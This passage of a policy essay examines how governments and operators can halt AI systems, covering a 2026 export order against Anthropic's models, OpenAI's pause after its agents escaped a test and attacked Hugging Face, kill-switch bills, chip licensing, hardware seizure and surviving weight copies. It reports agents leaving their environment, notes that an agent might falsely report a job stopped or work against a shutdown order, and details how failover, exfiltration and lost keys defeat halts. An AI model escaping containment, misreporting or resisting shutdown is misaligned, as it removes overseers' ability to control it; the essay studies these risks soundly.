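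The order's wording poorly suited that aim. According to the text thezvi quotes, Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models". A user abroad who sends a question to an American data center receives an answer, not the model. On a literal reading, thezvi argues, Anthropic could have kept answering from servers in the United States, though testing that reading against an angry government would have been reckless. An order to halt a service should name the service, because a company with less to lose might follow the order literally.

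Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order, saying that other public models could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was out of line with the findings.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day and was to return later on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

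The directive stopped a service but left the data centers running. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison received recommended one of them. The accelerators that had served Fable were free for other work, and the weights stayed in storage. The United States could give the order wherever the servers were, because Anthropic is an American company. A country that only hosted some of the servers would have had to approach the cloud company or the building owner.

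### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

Two months later, OpenAI stopped some of its own work without an order. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By OpenAI's definition, a model with such abilities can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

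The pause went beyond Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

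OpenAI had already stopped other work in July, right after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused inference on its research machines for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, and then its staff reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Many Astra workloads had still not resumed by mid-August. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack, and that the company was planning a limited release of Astra.

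In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models, but the company could continue training. OpenAI did the reverse in August, halting training while continuing to serve customers. It chose which jobs to stop by checking which tools and networks each could reach, a much better guide to danger than the model's name. This review took weeks, and only OpenAI's own staff knew the jobs well enough to do it. An official who wanted the same result would have to order a broad stop first and let the operator argue for exceptions. Almost all the evidence of what stopped comes from OpenAI itself.

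The company has since set deadlines for stopping suspicious activity. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is quick for a human decision, but a one-terabyte model could leave the building in 40 seconds over the two 100-gigabit connections that NVIDIA recommends as a minimum. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers.

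### The AI Kill Switch Act

The June directive relied on export law, while OpenAI's pause needed no legal authority. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) proposes a dedicated power. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, in July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules.

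Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference of the system;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training, so the rules would have to specify whether a company must be able to cancel a training run. The bill also leaves out some of the firms that hold the physical controls, such as landlords who only supply power and cooling and cloud companies that only rent out bare machines, because they do not offer an AI system to anyone.

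CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model's output, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would suit a hospital that uses the model, because the hospital would still have a working system while the suspect one was off.

After a serious incident, the government could order any of the four measures. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records that software and machines keep of their own activity. An orderly shutdown would therefore be better than a hard power-off, because staff would have to copy these records to separate storage before stopping the accelerators, or at least keep the site's storage running afterward. The company would also have to tell users about the order and confirm that it had complied,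 and the government would check.

The list of incidents that justify an order is fairly narrow. It covers unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control. A report of weak safeguards, like Amazon's in June, would probably not qualify. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company might claim that exclusion. However, the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

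A company could ask the government to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If it defied the order, it could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company near the $500 million threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from the system would still take in more each day than the maximum fine.

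The bill went to committee. Perez wrote in October that Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems. An executive order on AI from early June did not create one either. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month, under protest, at the administration's request.

### The UK amendments

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) is an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel with eleven co-sponsors from several parties. Known as NC12, it would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that it runs, in an emergency with a catastrophic risk.

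The amendment would require data center operators to install whatever equipment they need to carry out a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular drills. If they failed to do so, the government could close the premises or turn off the systems itself.

The amendment does not specify the equipment, which at the example site could be a tested script that cancels every job, remote controls on the racks' power supplies, or both. The secure channel must keep messages secret and also let staff confirm that an order to shut down 100 MW of computers is genuine. Otherwise, anyone who could imitate the minister could halt the site. Drills would show whether the right people answer at night and whether the script still works after a software update. The operator could rehearse on ten racks without much loss, but that would not show how the whole site behaves when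 everything stops.

NC12 applies only if the AI system that causes the emergency is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a test, like those in the Hugging Face attack, might not count. A later version, proposed in the House of Lords by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, closes this gap by including any AI system that operates from a data center. It also extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

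On September 11, 2026, the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, gives the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, or if others developed it there. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in a Slovenian technology magazine, reports a similar view from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers a single country's switch unworkable without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure.

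Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the power would protect critical national infrastructure, and that the Hugging Face attack would be the first of many unless governments act. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the advocacy group ControlAI backs both legislators. Simon Edwards, who runs the security testing company SE Labs, told ITPro that AI tools had already gone rogue and that the country needed a serious conversation about containing them.

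The government's objection is strong for models that run abroad, as most of the leading ones do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, notes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. If a model on servers in Texas attacked British hospitals, shutting down a data center in Slough would not help. The objection is much weaker if the attack comes from machines in Slough. A shutdown would stop those machines at once and give the government time to deal with any copies of the model elsewhere. NC12 would be useful in fewer emergencies than its supporters suggest, but it has no obvious substitute in those emergencies.

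The Commons debated new clauses for the bill on June 16 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and the bill went to the Lords without new clause 12 (NC12). The government has since taken a different approach. On October 12 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. He told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

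A week later the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith says it would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalize those that refuse. These powers could help officials decide when to order a shutdown, but would not let them order one. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, still listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in UK regulation.

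### When the operator does not stop

Such an order can fail because the operator is slow to act. In June, Anthropic's engineers needed to make only a small change to their service, yet Fable stayed online for nearly nine hours after the phone call. Much of that time went to argument, which is reasonable when an official doesn't explain the order. A foreign operator may also need to check whether the caller has authority over it. Agreeing on contacts and procedures in advance would shorten the delay but not prevent arguments over the order.

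An unwilling operator could fake compliance, which is worse than delay. It could withdraw a model from the public and keep using it internally, or cancel a training run and restart it at another site under another name. Both would look much like compliance from outside, so the government needs independent proof that the operator has obeyed. The cloud company and the building owner are a useful fallback because they can shut down machines or racks without the developer's help.

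Some operators may be willing to comply but unable to. An intruder with stolen passwords could lock the staff out of the control plane, or a network failure could cut them off from it, as happened at Facebook. The staff would then have to use the separate management network or walk to the racks. This is a good reason for the installed equipment in NC12 to include at least one control that works by hand.

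The operator may also lack accurate information about its own workloads. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If a government had ordered OpenAI to stop the responsible workload on the first day, the company would not have known which one to stop. The problem could get worse as operators hand more of their data center operations to AI agents. An agent that manages the scheduler could report that a job has ended when it is still running, either by mistake or because the agent is working against the order. Staff can check the report against something the agent does not control, such as a power meter on the rack.

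Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, the missing element was mostly technical for AI agents and physical harms, and mostly legal or institutional for other kinds of harm. A law that lets officials order a stop would therefore be less effective for agents than for other AI systems, unless it also required companies to build the controls needed to stop them.

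### Off-switches built into chips

Another proposal would reduce the dependence on the operator by making each accelerator need permission to run. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that checks for a valid license. The exchange works roughly as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, and the operator sends it to a licensing authority.
2. The authority adds its permission for a limited amount of use and signs the message with a secret key.
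3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its circuits and checks that the random number matches.
4. The chip runs until it has used up the permission, and then it needs a new license.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old license. Petrie's main addition is to put thousands of separate checking circuits in each accelerator, so that tampering with the chip to disable one leaves the others in place.

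The authority halts a site by no longer renewing its licenses. How quickly the site stops depends on how long the licenses last. If each license at the example site lasts 30 days and renewals are spread evenly, 1,440 accelerators shut off each day after the authority stops renewing, half are off after 15 days, and the last shut off after 30. A large training run would falter well before then, but a small inference service could move to the accelerators with the newest licenses. One-day licenses would stop everything within a day, but they would also make every site depend on the authority's computers. If those computers failed for more than a day, all the licensed accelerators in the world could stop.

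Expiring licenses would make network isolation more effective, because an isolated site would stop when its licenses ran out unless someone carried new ones into the building.

Petrie's paper describes a design, not a product. The basic parts are familiar, since chips already check signatures on the software they load and Petrie's circuits use standard components. Making the chip resist an owner who can take it apart in a laboratory is harder, and engineers would have to test that resistance on real hardware. A new feature also takes years to reach large numbers of data centers, and accelerators made without it would keep working, including all 43,200 at the example site.

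The main objection is that anyone who held or stole the signing key could switch off a large part of the world's AI computing. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because these would be a gift to hackers. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to object, since few countries want to buy accelerators that a foreign government can turn off. A few days before Reber wrote, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in chips it sold in China.

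Several parties could share the key, but the number of signatures required for a renewal would also determine how many refusals it takes to halt the chips. If all five members of a group must sign, any one of them can halt the chips by refusing. If any three are enough, a halt takes three refusals. Requiring all five signatures protects better against a stolen key, but it also lets a single member shut down a rival's data centers.

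A host government might not be in the group that shares the key. Most accelerators come from American companies, so the United States would be well placed to control the licenses. A foreign authority might then be able to halt data centers in another country when that country's own government could not. To be able to halt a site through the chips itself, the host government would have to negotiate a share of the key before allowing them into the country.

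## Seizing the site and the hardware

Even if a host government has no share in a key that controls the chips, it can send officials to the building. "Seizure" can mean taking control of the premises, disabling the equipment in place, or removing it. The times below are estimates for the example site, counted from when officials arrive.

| Act | People needed | When the accelerators stop | Time for the whole site | Time to undo |
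|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control of the premises | Police, and engineers who know the building | Only when someone uses a control inside | About an hour if staff cooperate | Hours |
| Disabling equipment in place | Electricians and data center technicians | Within minutes | Several hours to a day | Hours to days |
| Carrying equipment away | Technicians, movers and drivers | When crews unplug each rack, if not before | About ten days with 120 people | Weeks or longer |

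### Taking control of the premises

A 100 MW data center has many locked doors but perhaps only 20 to 50 people on a shift. Officers show the guards the order, have them open the doors, and go to the control room, electrical rooms, generator yards, meet-me room and server halls. They move staff away from the consoles but keep the power and cooling engineers at work under supervision, because without them there might be nobody in the building who knows how to shut it down safely.

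Control of the premises gives a government access to every other means of halting the site. Its technicians can open the breakers, keep the generators off, unplug the fiber, or use the emergency power-off controls if the site has them. But entering the building doesn't by itself stop the accelerators, and the operator's remote staff, who may be able to see the officers arrive on the security cameras, could erase data or lock accounts before anyone reached the control room. The government can prevent this by having the carriers cut the network links at the moment of entry, although this also cuts off remote staff who might have helped.

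Police faced an uncooperative operator at CyberBunker, a data center in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, Germany, that hosted criminal websites. In September 2019, more than 600 officers raided it and seized roughly 200 servers, according to Data Center Dynamics. The bunker had iron doors and went five floors underground. The regional police chief, Johannes Kunz, said officers had also cracked its digital protections, DW reported. None of the suspects were there during the raid. Police kept them away from the controls by arresting seven people elsewhere, some at a local restaurant.

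That was about three officers per server, but the number needed depends on the size of the premises, the doors and the resistance police expect, not on the number of servers. A large company with a business to protect would probably let police in, so a few dozen officers might be enough for the example site, even with its 10,800 machines.

### Disabling the racks where they stand

Once officials control the building, they can stop all the racks within hours without moving them. Electricians open and lock the breakers, and technicians then unplug each rack. The power cables, called whips, are heavy, and Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* notes that pulling one out may take two people. It also warns that a machine's power button does not cut all its current. If two technicians need five minutes per rack, ten pairs can unplug all 600 racks in five hours.

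The technicians can also take the power whips. A basic Lenovo rack has three pairs, so the example site would have about 3,600 whips. Removing them does no damage but makes the halt harder to reverse, because the racks can't run until someone delivers replacements. The racks stay in the clean, temperature-controlled rooms built for them.

Disabling equipment in place leaves everything the operator needs for a restart in the building, except perhaps the cables, so the government has to guard the site for as long as it wants the halt to last.

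### How long removal would take

Removing a rack takes much more work than unplugging it. A crew first records the rack's serial number and photographs the cabling. It then disconnects the cables, closes the coolant valves, detaches the hoses and blows the coolant out with compressed air, which takes about ten minutes for each manifold, the vertical pipe that distributes coolant to the machines. Lenovo's instructions call for a trained technician with eye protection, gloves, a spill kit and a 30-liter waste container. If 600 racks each filled one container, the crews would have to dispose of 18,000 liters of used coolant.

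A full rack weighs an estimated 1.4 tonnes. Lenovo lists 185 kg for the empty rack, 29 kg for each of the 18 compute trays (the machines that hold the accelerators), 17 kg for each of the nine switch trays that connect them, and 11 kg for each of two management switches. These total about 880 kg, and power shelves, pipes and copper cabling account for the rest. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives 1.36 tonnes for a complete GB200-generation rack.

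At 1.4 tonnes each, 600 racks weigh 840 tonnes. NVIDIA lists one of its smaller AI servers at 168 kg bare and 207.6 kg packaged, about 24 percent more. If packaging adds the same share to the racks' weight, the total is roughly 1,040 tonnes.

The number of truckloads depends more on space than on weight. Oxide, which sells complete server racks, gives a crate width of 1.5 meters in its *Site Requirements*, too wide for two crates to stand side by side in a trailer. If each crate also takes up 1.5 meters of a 16-meter trailer's length, ten fit in one truck, and moving the whole site takes 60 truckloads. If crews wrapped the racks in blankets instead, they could load 14 per truck, assuming a 20-tonne limit, and would need 43 truckloads.

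Suppose a crew of four takes four hours to disconnect, drain, crate and load one rack. Each crew could then handle two racks in an eight-hour day, so removing 600 racks would take 300 crew-days. Thirty crews, or 120 people, would finish in ten days and fill six trucks a day. If each rack took eight hours, they would need 20 days.

The building can slow the work further. With two loading docks, moving 60 racks a day would leave 16 minutes of dock time for each. Lenovo warns that rolling a loaded rack over a raised floor may require plates to spread its weight. Elevators could also be a problem. Oxide asks for a capacity of 3,000 pounds (1.36 tonnes) for its own rack, but a crated AI rack would weigh about 1.7 tonnes. Removing the compute and switch trays first would make the rack 675 kg lighter, but the crew would have 27 more items to pack.

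### The Twitter move

Elon Musk's removal of Twitter's servers from a Sacramento data center in December 2022 shows how fast a crew can work if it ignores most precautions. Twitter had about 5,200 racks there, each weighing about 2,500 pounds, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story*. A manager had told Musk that leaving safely would take six to nine months. Musk flew in, pried up a floor panel with a pocket knife and unplugged a rack. By 3 p.m. on the first day of loading, the team had loaded four racks onto a truck.

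The move soon sped up. Business Insider reports that the team moved more than 700 racks in three days, using every available truck in Sacramento. The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* gives a similar figure. Those racks weighed about 790 tonnes, almost as much as the 600 racks at the example site.

A government should not plan on matching that pace. The movers rolled the racks out without crates, and the accounts mention no coolant to drain. The movers also had not erased the users' data before unplugging the machines, so they padlocked the trucks and tracked the servers with Apple AirTags. Officials who need a court to accept the hardware as evidence would have to keep better records. The managers' estimate is also a poor guide, because it included keeping the service running during the move.

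Shutting down a data center may disrupt services elsewhere that depend on it. Musk told the BBC that the Sacramento shutdown was "quite catastrophic", according to Fortune (2023), because Twitter's software relied on the site in ways he had not known about. A month before that interview, he had put the number of hard-coded references to the site at 70,000. If a company's own chief executive can be unaware of such dependencies, a host government probably can't tell in advance which services elsewhere would fail.

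### Taking only some parts

Officials can reduce the work by taking only selected parts. The estimates below assume that two technicians need 15 minutes to remove, label and pack a tray or switch, and one technician needs two minutes per storage drive. They also assume that each switch between racks weighs 15 kg and the site's shared storage holds 100 petabytes on 30-terabyte drives.

| Parts taken | Number | Packed weight | Truckloads | Person-days | What could still run |
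|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole racks | 600 | 1,040 tonnes | 60 | 1,200 | No AI workloads |
| Compute trays | 10,800 | 390 tonnes | 20 | 680 | No AI workloads |
| Switch trays inside the racks | 5,400 | 110 tonnes | 6 | 340 | Smaller models on single machines, and slower work across several |
| All compute-network switches between racks | 4,900 | 90 tonnes | 5 | 300 | Inference on single racks, and slower training over the storage network |
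| Top layer of those switches only | 675 | 13 tonnes | 1 | 40 | Training and inference in groups of eight racks |
| Drives in the shared storage | 3,300 | Under 1 tonne | 1 van | 14 | Models already loaded or cached |

Taking the compute trays is the best choice if the aim is to deprive the operator of its accelerators. It requires a third as many trucks and little more than half as much labor as taking whole racks, and the racks left behind are mostly metal, pipes and power supplies.

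The switch figures come from NVIDIA's design for 128 racks, which has 512 switches in its bottom layer, 384 in the middle and 144 at the top. Scaling that design to 600 racks gives about 4,900 switches, though a real network of this size might need more. Seizing only the top-layer switches would split the site into 75 groups of eight racks, each with 576 accelerators. That is too few for the largest training runs but enough to train smaller models or serve large ones.

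If officials take all three layers, the compute network no longer connects the racks, but each rack still acts like what NVIDIA advertises as "a single, massive GPU" and can serve a trillion-weight model. The separate storage network also continues to link the racks. In NVIDIA's design, it gives each machine 400 gigabits per second, a quarter of what the compute network provides. An operator could probably reroute a training run over the storage network and continue more slowly, so officials who want to stop large-scale training have to disconnect both networks.

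Taking the switch trays inside the racks would leave each machine with a group of four accelerators. HPE, which also sells these racks, lists up to 1.1 terabytes of accelerator memory per machine, so a trillion-weight model would barely fit and would leave little memory for processing users' requests. Smaller models would fit easily, but staff would have to reconfigure the machines to work without the switches.

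Storage drives are the easiest parts to carry. Ten people could remove those in the shared storage in less than two days, and the load would fit in a van. But a model already in accelerator memory could keep answering questions without the shared storage. The compute trays also have their own drives. NVIDIA (2025) lists five per tray in its DGX GB200 system, or 54,000 across the example site, and explains that software can use them to cache data or save temporary checkpoints. In Lenovo's version, the data drives are inside the tray, so technicians would have to open all 10,800 trays to remove them, which would take about as long as removing the trays themselves.

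Removing only some of the equipment works best after the power is off. Otherwise the rest keeps running, and the operator can start ordering replacements. Many suppliers stock switches and drives, but new accelerators may take months to arrive.

### Seizing the wrong machines

Agents seizing hardware can take too much, as in the FBI's 2009 raids in Dallas. On April 2 they raided Core IP Networks, which rented out space for servers. The search warrant listed a single cabinet as the target, according to CIO's *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*, but *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reported that agents appeared to have confiscated every server in a facility used by about 50 businesses.

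One of the 50 businesses was Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers and was not under investigation. The FBI took all its servers and backup tapes, which effectively shut the company down. Liquid Motors sued the same day, but a federal court refused to order the FBI to return the servers, as Zetter (2009) reported in *Wired*. Agents had raided another Dallas hosting company, Crydon, on March 12. Its owner told reporters it had more than 300 customers, according to Data Center Knowledge.

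The FBI defended the raids, which were part of an investigation into telephone fraud against AT&T and Verizon. A spokesman told Zetter that a judge would not have signed the warrant without good reason. Core IP's chief executive denied any illegal activity, but the suspicion had some basis. *Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy* (2010) describes the charges that followed. Still, a strong case against one customer did not protect the others from the raids.

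The FBI made a similar mistake two years later, according to DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company. In June 2011, agents raided its space in a Virginia data center. Its chief executive, Sergej Ostroumow, told the International Business Times (*Web hosting firm says FBI took servers in raid*) that the agents wanted one client's servers but also took tens of unrelated ones. The websites of at least 120 companies went down and were still offline 35 hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). The FBI declined to comment.

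Officials might find the right hardware more easily at an AI data center, because the site has a few hundred large racks rather than a jumble of small servers. If one company uses the whole site, there may be no other customer's hardware to take by mistake. But cloud companies move workloads between racks, sometimes within minutes, so a warrant that names a rack could be out of date when officials arrive. They would need the cloud company's current records and someone who can read them.

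### Custody

Seizures can last much longer than planned. In January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a file-sharing service accused of mass copyright infringement. Many of its files were on 1,103 servers owned by Carpathia Hosting, an American company. The servers held 25 petabytes of data. Agents searched them but left them with Carpathia, which had ended Megaupload's lease and could neither rent them out nor erase them.

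Carpathia asked the court for relief that March. It was paying $9,000 a day for the space, according to the U.S. government's reply, but that lease was about to end and the company was moving the servers to its own premises. The government doubted that the $37,000 a month Carpathia claimed for the new space was a real expense. Three years later, Carpathia was still asking for help with the same 1,103 servers in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015). According to TorrentFreak's *Hosting Company Wants to Wipe 1,103 Megaupload Servers*, a reporter who had stored work on Megaupload had asked the court six times to arrange the return of his data, without success.

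A similar delay at an AI data center would cost far more. Idle accelerators at the example site cost $3.1 million a day, more than 300 times Carpathia's rent. After three and a half years in custody, the hardware would also be several generations behind and worth a fraction of its original price, so the seizure may not be reversible even if the owner gets the same machines back.

Physical damage is easier to prevent. Lenovo allows a rack to be stored at −40 to 70°C if it is filled with pressurized nitrogen, as it is when shipped. If the rack still contains the usual mixture of water and glycol, the minimum is 10°C, so an unheated warehouse in winter could be too cold. The storage space also has to be dry, clean and secure, with a record of everyone who handles each item.

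Keeping the racks in the original building avoids most of these problems. The government seals the doors, posts guards and leaves a small amount of power on for fire detection and humidity control. One guard post staffed around the clock takes about five people. If the owner wins in court, its technicians can reconnect the racks where they stand, whereas racks that were removed have to be brought back and reinstalled. HPE's installation service for a similar rack includes connecting power and cooling, adding coolant and commissioning the cooling equipment. Returning and reinstalling 600 racks would probably take at least as long as removing them.

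Seizing the hardware does not stop the people who ran it from starting again. At least two of the men accused in the CyberBunker case had already lost an earlier bunker-based hosting business to a police raid, according to Krebs on Security (2019).

### Sale, destruction and official use

A government that has taken custody of the machines usually needs a court to order forfeiture before it owns them, and this can take years. Once it owns them, it can destroy them, sell them or use them itself.

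In 2021, police in Miri, Malaysia, used a steamroller to crush 1,069 cryptocurrency mining machines that they had seized from people accused of stealing electricity. The machines were worth about $1.25 million. The example site's 600 AI racks would cost about $1.8 billion, at an assumed price of $3 million each, so few finance ministries would agree to destroy them.

Recent seizures of AI chips have been much smaller than that. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash from a network accused of smuggling chips to China. Even if all $50 million had been accelerators at $30,000 each, the seizure would have included fewer than 1,700 of them, or 4 percent of the number at the example site. Smuggled chips in boxes are also easier to seize, since they have no users or running workloads.

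Selling the accelerators would recover much of their value but would return them to use. A sale to a more careful company might be acceptable if the government had closed the site because its operator was reckless, but a sale would defeat the purpose if the government wanted less AI computing in the world. The government could restrict where and how the buyer used the accelerators, but it would then have to keep checking that the buyer complied.

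The government would be most tempted to use the seized data center itself, because it would already have a working building with power, cooling and fast networks. It would still need engineers, replacement parts and software support, and the hardware manufacturer might refuse to help or be forbidden to by its home government. A country with skilled engineers could probably get part of the site running within weeks by erasing the machines and installing its own software.

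A government that can use seized accelerators itself may be tempted to seize a site for the hardware rather than for safety. Foreign companies may avoid building in a country where the state could use a safety order to take billions of dollars of their hardware. A seizure order could reduce that fear by naming an independent custodian, forbidding anyone to run the accelerators while the case is open, and setting a date by which a court must decide whether the owner gets them back.

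## Model weights and copies that outlast a halt

Of the four means, only seizing the hardware takes stored weights away from the operator, and it takes only the copies in that building. The other three leave the weights on drives at the site. A large commercial model is usually stored at several other sites too, so the effect of a halt on a particular model depends on where the copies are and who has the machines to run them.

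### What each kind of memory keeps

Accelerator memory and a machine's main memory store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh it many times a second. When the power fails, the refreshing stops and the contents fade within seconds, or within minutes if the chips are very cold. Drives don't need refreshing because flash drives trap their charges behind an insulating layer and hard disks record data magnetically.

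| Place | What it usually holds | After the power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights in use and the requests being processed | Contents fade within seconds |
| Main memory | Weights on their way to the accelerators, and decryption keys | Contents fade within seconds |
| Drives inside the machines | Cached weights and temporary checkpoints | Contents remain |
| Shared storage | Finished models, checkpoints, training data and logs | Contents remain |
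| Backups at another site | Older copies of all of these | No effect |

A power cut stops a model without deleting it. The last checkpoint of a training run also survives. It is usually several times larger than the weights alone, because it includes the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them. Someone who only wants to run the model can leave out the averages and copy a much smaller file.

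Flash drives eventually lose data when stored without power. The industry standard for data center drives requires a fully worn drive to retain data for only three months without power at 40°C, although a lightly used drive in a cool room should retain it for years. Officials therefore can't rely on storage time to erase a dangerous model. If they hold flash drives as evidence, they should copy them early, because a court case can last years.

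Deleting the weights takes deliberate work. Overwriting a 30-terabyte hard disk at 250 megabytes per second takes 33 hours. If the operator has encrypted the disk, destroying the key makes the data unreadable in seconds.

### Encryption and the loss of keys

Operators commonly encrypt stored weights so that a stolen drive is useless by itself. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, kept on a separate key server, encrypts the first. When a machine starts a workload, it proves its identity to the key server, obtains the first key and decrypts the weights as it loads them. It keeps that key in main memory, so it loses the key when it loses power.

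Cutting the machines off from the key server does not stop a model that is already running, because its weights have been decrypted. But if the machines then lose power, they can't load the model again until they can reach the server. If the key server is in the building, officials who seize the site control the restart. If it is abroad, the operator controls the restart and can also refuse to unlock the drives for investigators.

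A modern 256-bit key is practically impossible to guess, so losing the keys makes stored weights permanently unusable unless someone has kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. Operators keep backup keys because they know how much they could lose, and key services guard against hasty deletion. Amazon's service normally blocks a key as soon as a customer asks to delete it but waits at least seven days before destroying it. A government that orders an operator to destroy its keys would have trouble confirming that no backup remains.

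Stronger designs would keep the keys inside the accelerators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, proposes that each accelerator have a key store that the rest of the machine can't read. Weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt them. They would still be unencrypted in its memory during computation, so the draft also calls for protecting that memory against physical tampering. Current products fall short of the proposal. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, depends on the machine's main processor.

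A related idea is a model that runs only on particular hardware, so a leaked copy would be useless elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues give this their lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning it has no working prototype.

### The same model at other sites

Companies run popular models at many sites, partly to keep them available when one site fails. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, snowan's notes on an account that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude runs on three kinds of accelerator and is available through Anthropic's own service and the Amazon and Google clouds. An order that stopped Claude at one Amazon site would leave its other deployments in place.

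Moving users to another site, known as failover, can be automatic. Software that directs traffic sends each site a small test request every few seconds. If a site fails several tests in a row, the software divides its users among the remaining sites. Requests in progress fail, but the users' own software often retries them. The process can take less than a minute, which partly supports the UK government's argument that a national shutdown does little about systems abroad.

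Failover works only if the other sites have room. For equal sites that share the load evenly, the new load is

load on each remaining site = old load × number of sites ÷ number remaining

Suppose a developer runs a model at five sites, each at 75 percent of its capacity. If a host government halts one, the other four rise to 94 percent and users may notice nothing. If it halts two, the remaining three would have to run at 125 percent of capacity to meet demand, so a fifth of requests would have to wait or fail. The developer could free capacity by pausing training or moving some users to a smaller model.

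In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) explains that the usual redundancy failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that Amazon can normally absorb the loss of one data center, but that losing several in the same zone may leave too little capacity. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. It expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A government could also defeat regional failover, without physical damage, by lawfully halting every site in its territory, but customers could still move their work to other countries.

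Failover can also fall short when only one site fails. On September 3, 2026, an outage at a Memphis compute center disrupted SpaceXAI's model, Grok. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that both the eastern and western US versions of SpaceXAI's developer service had problems, and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI also apologized to its "impacted compute partners", so the outage affected other companies that used the site.

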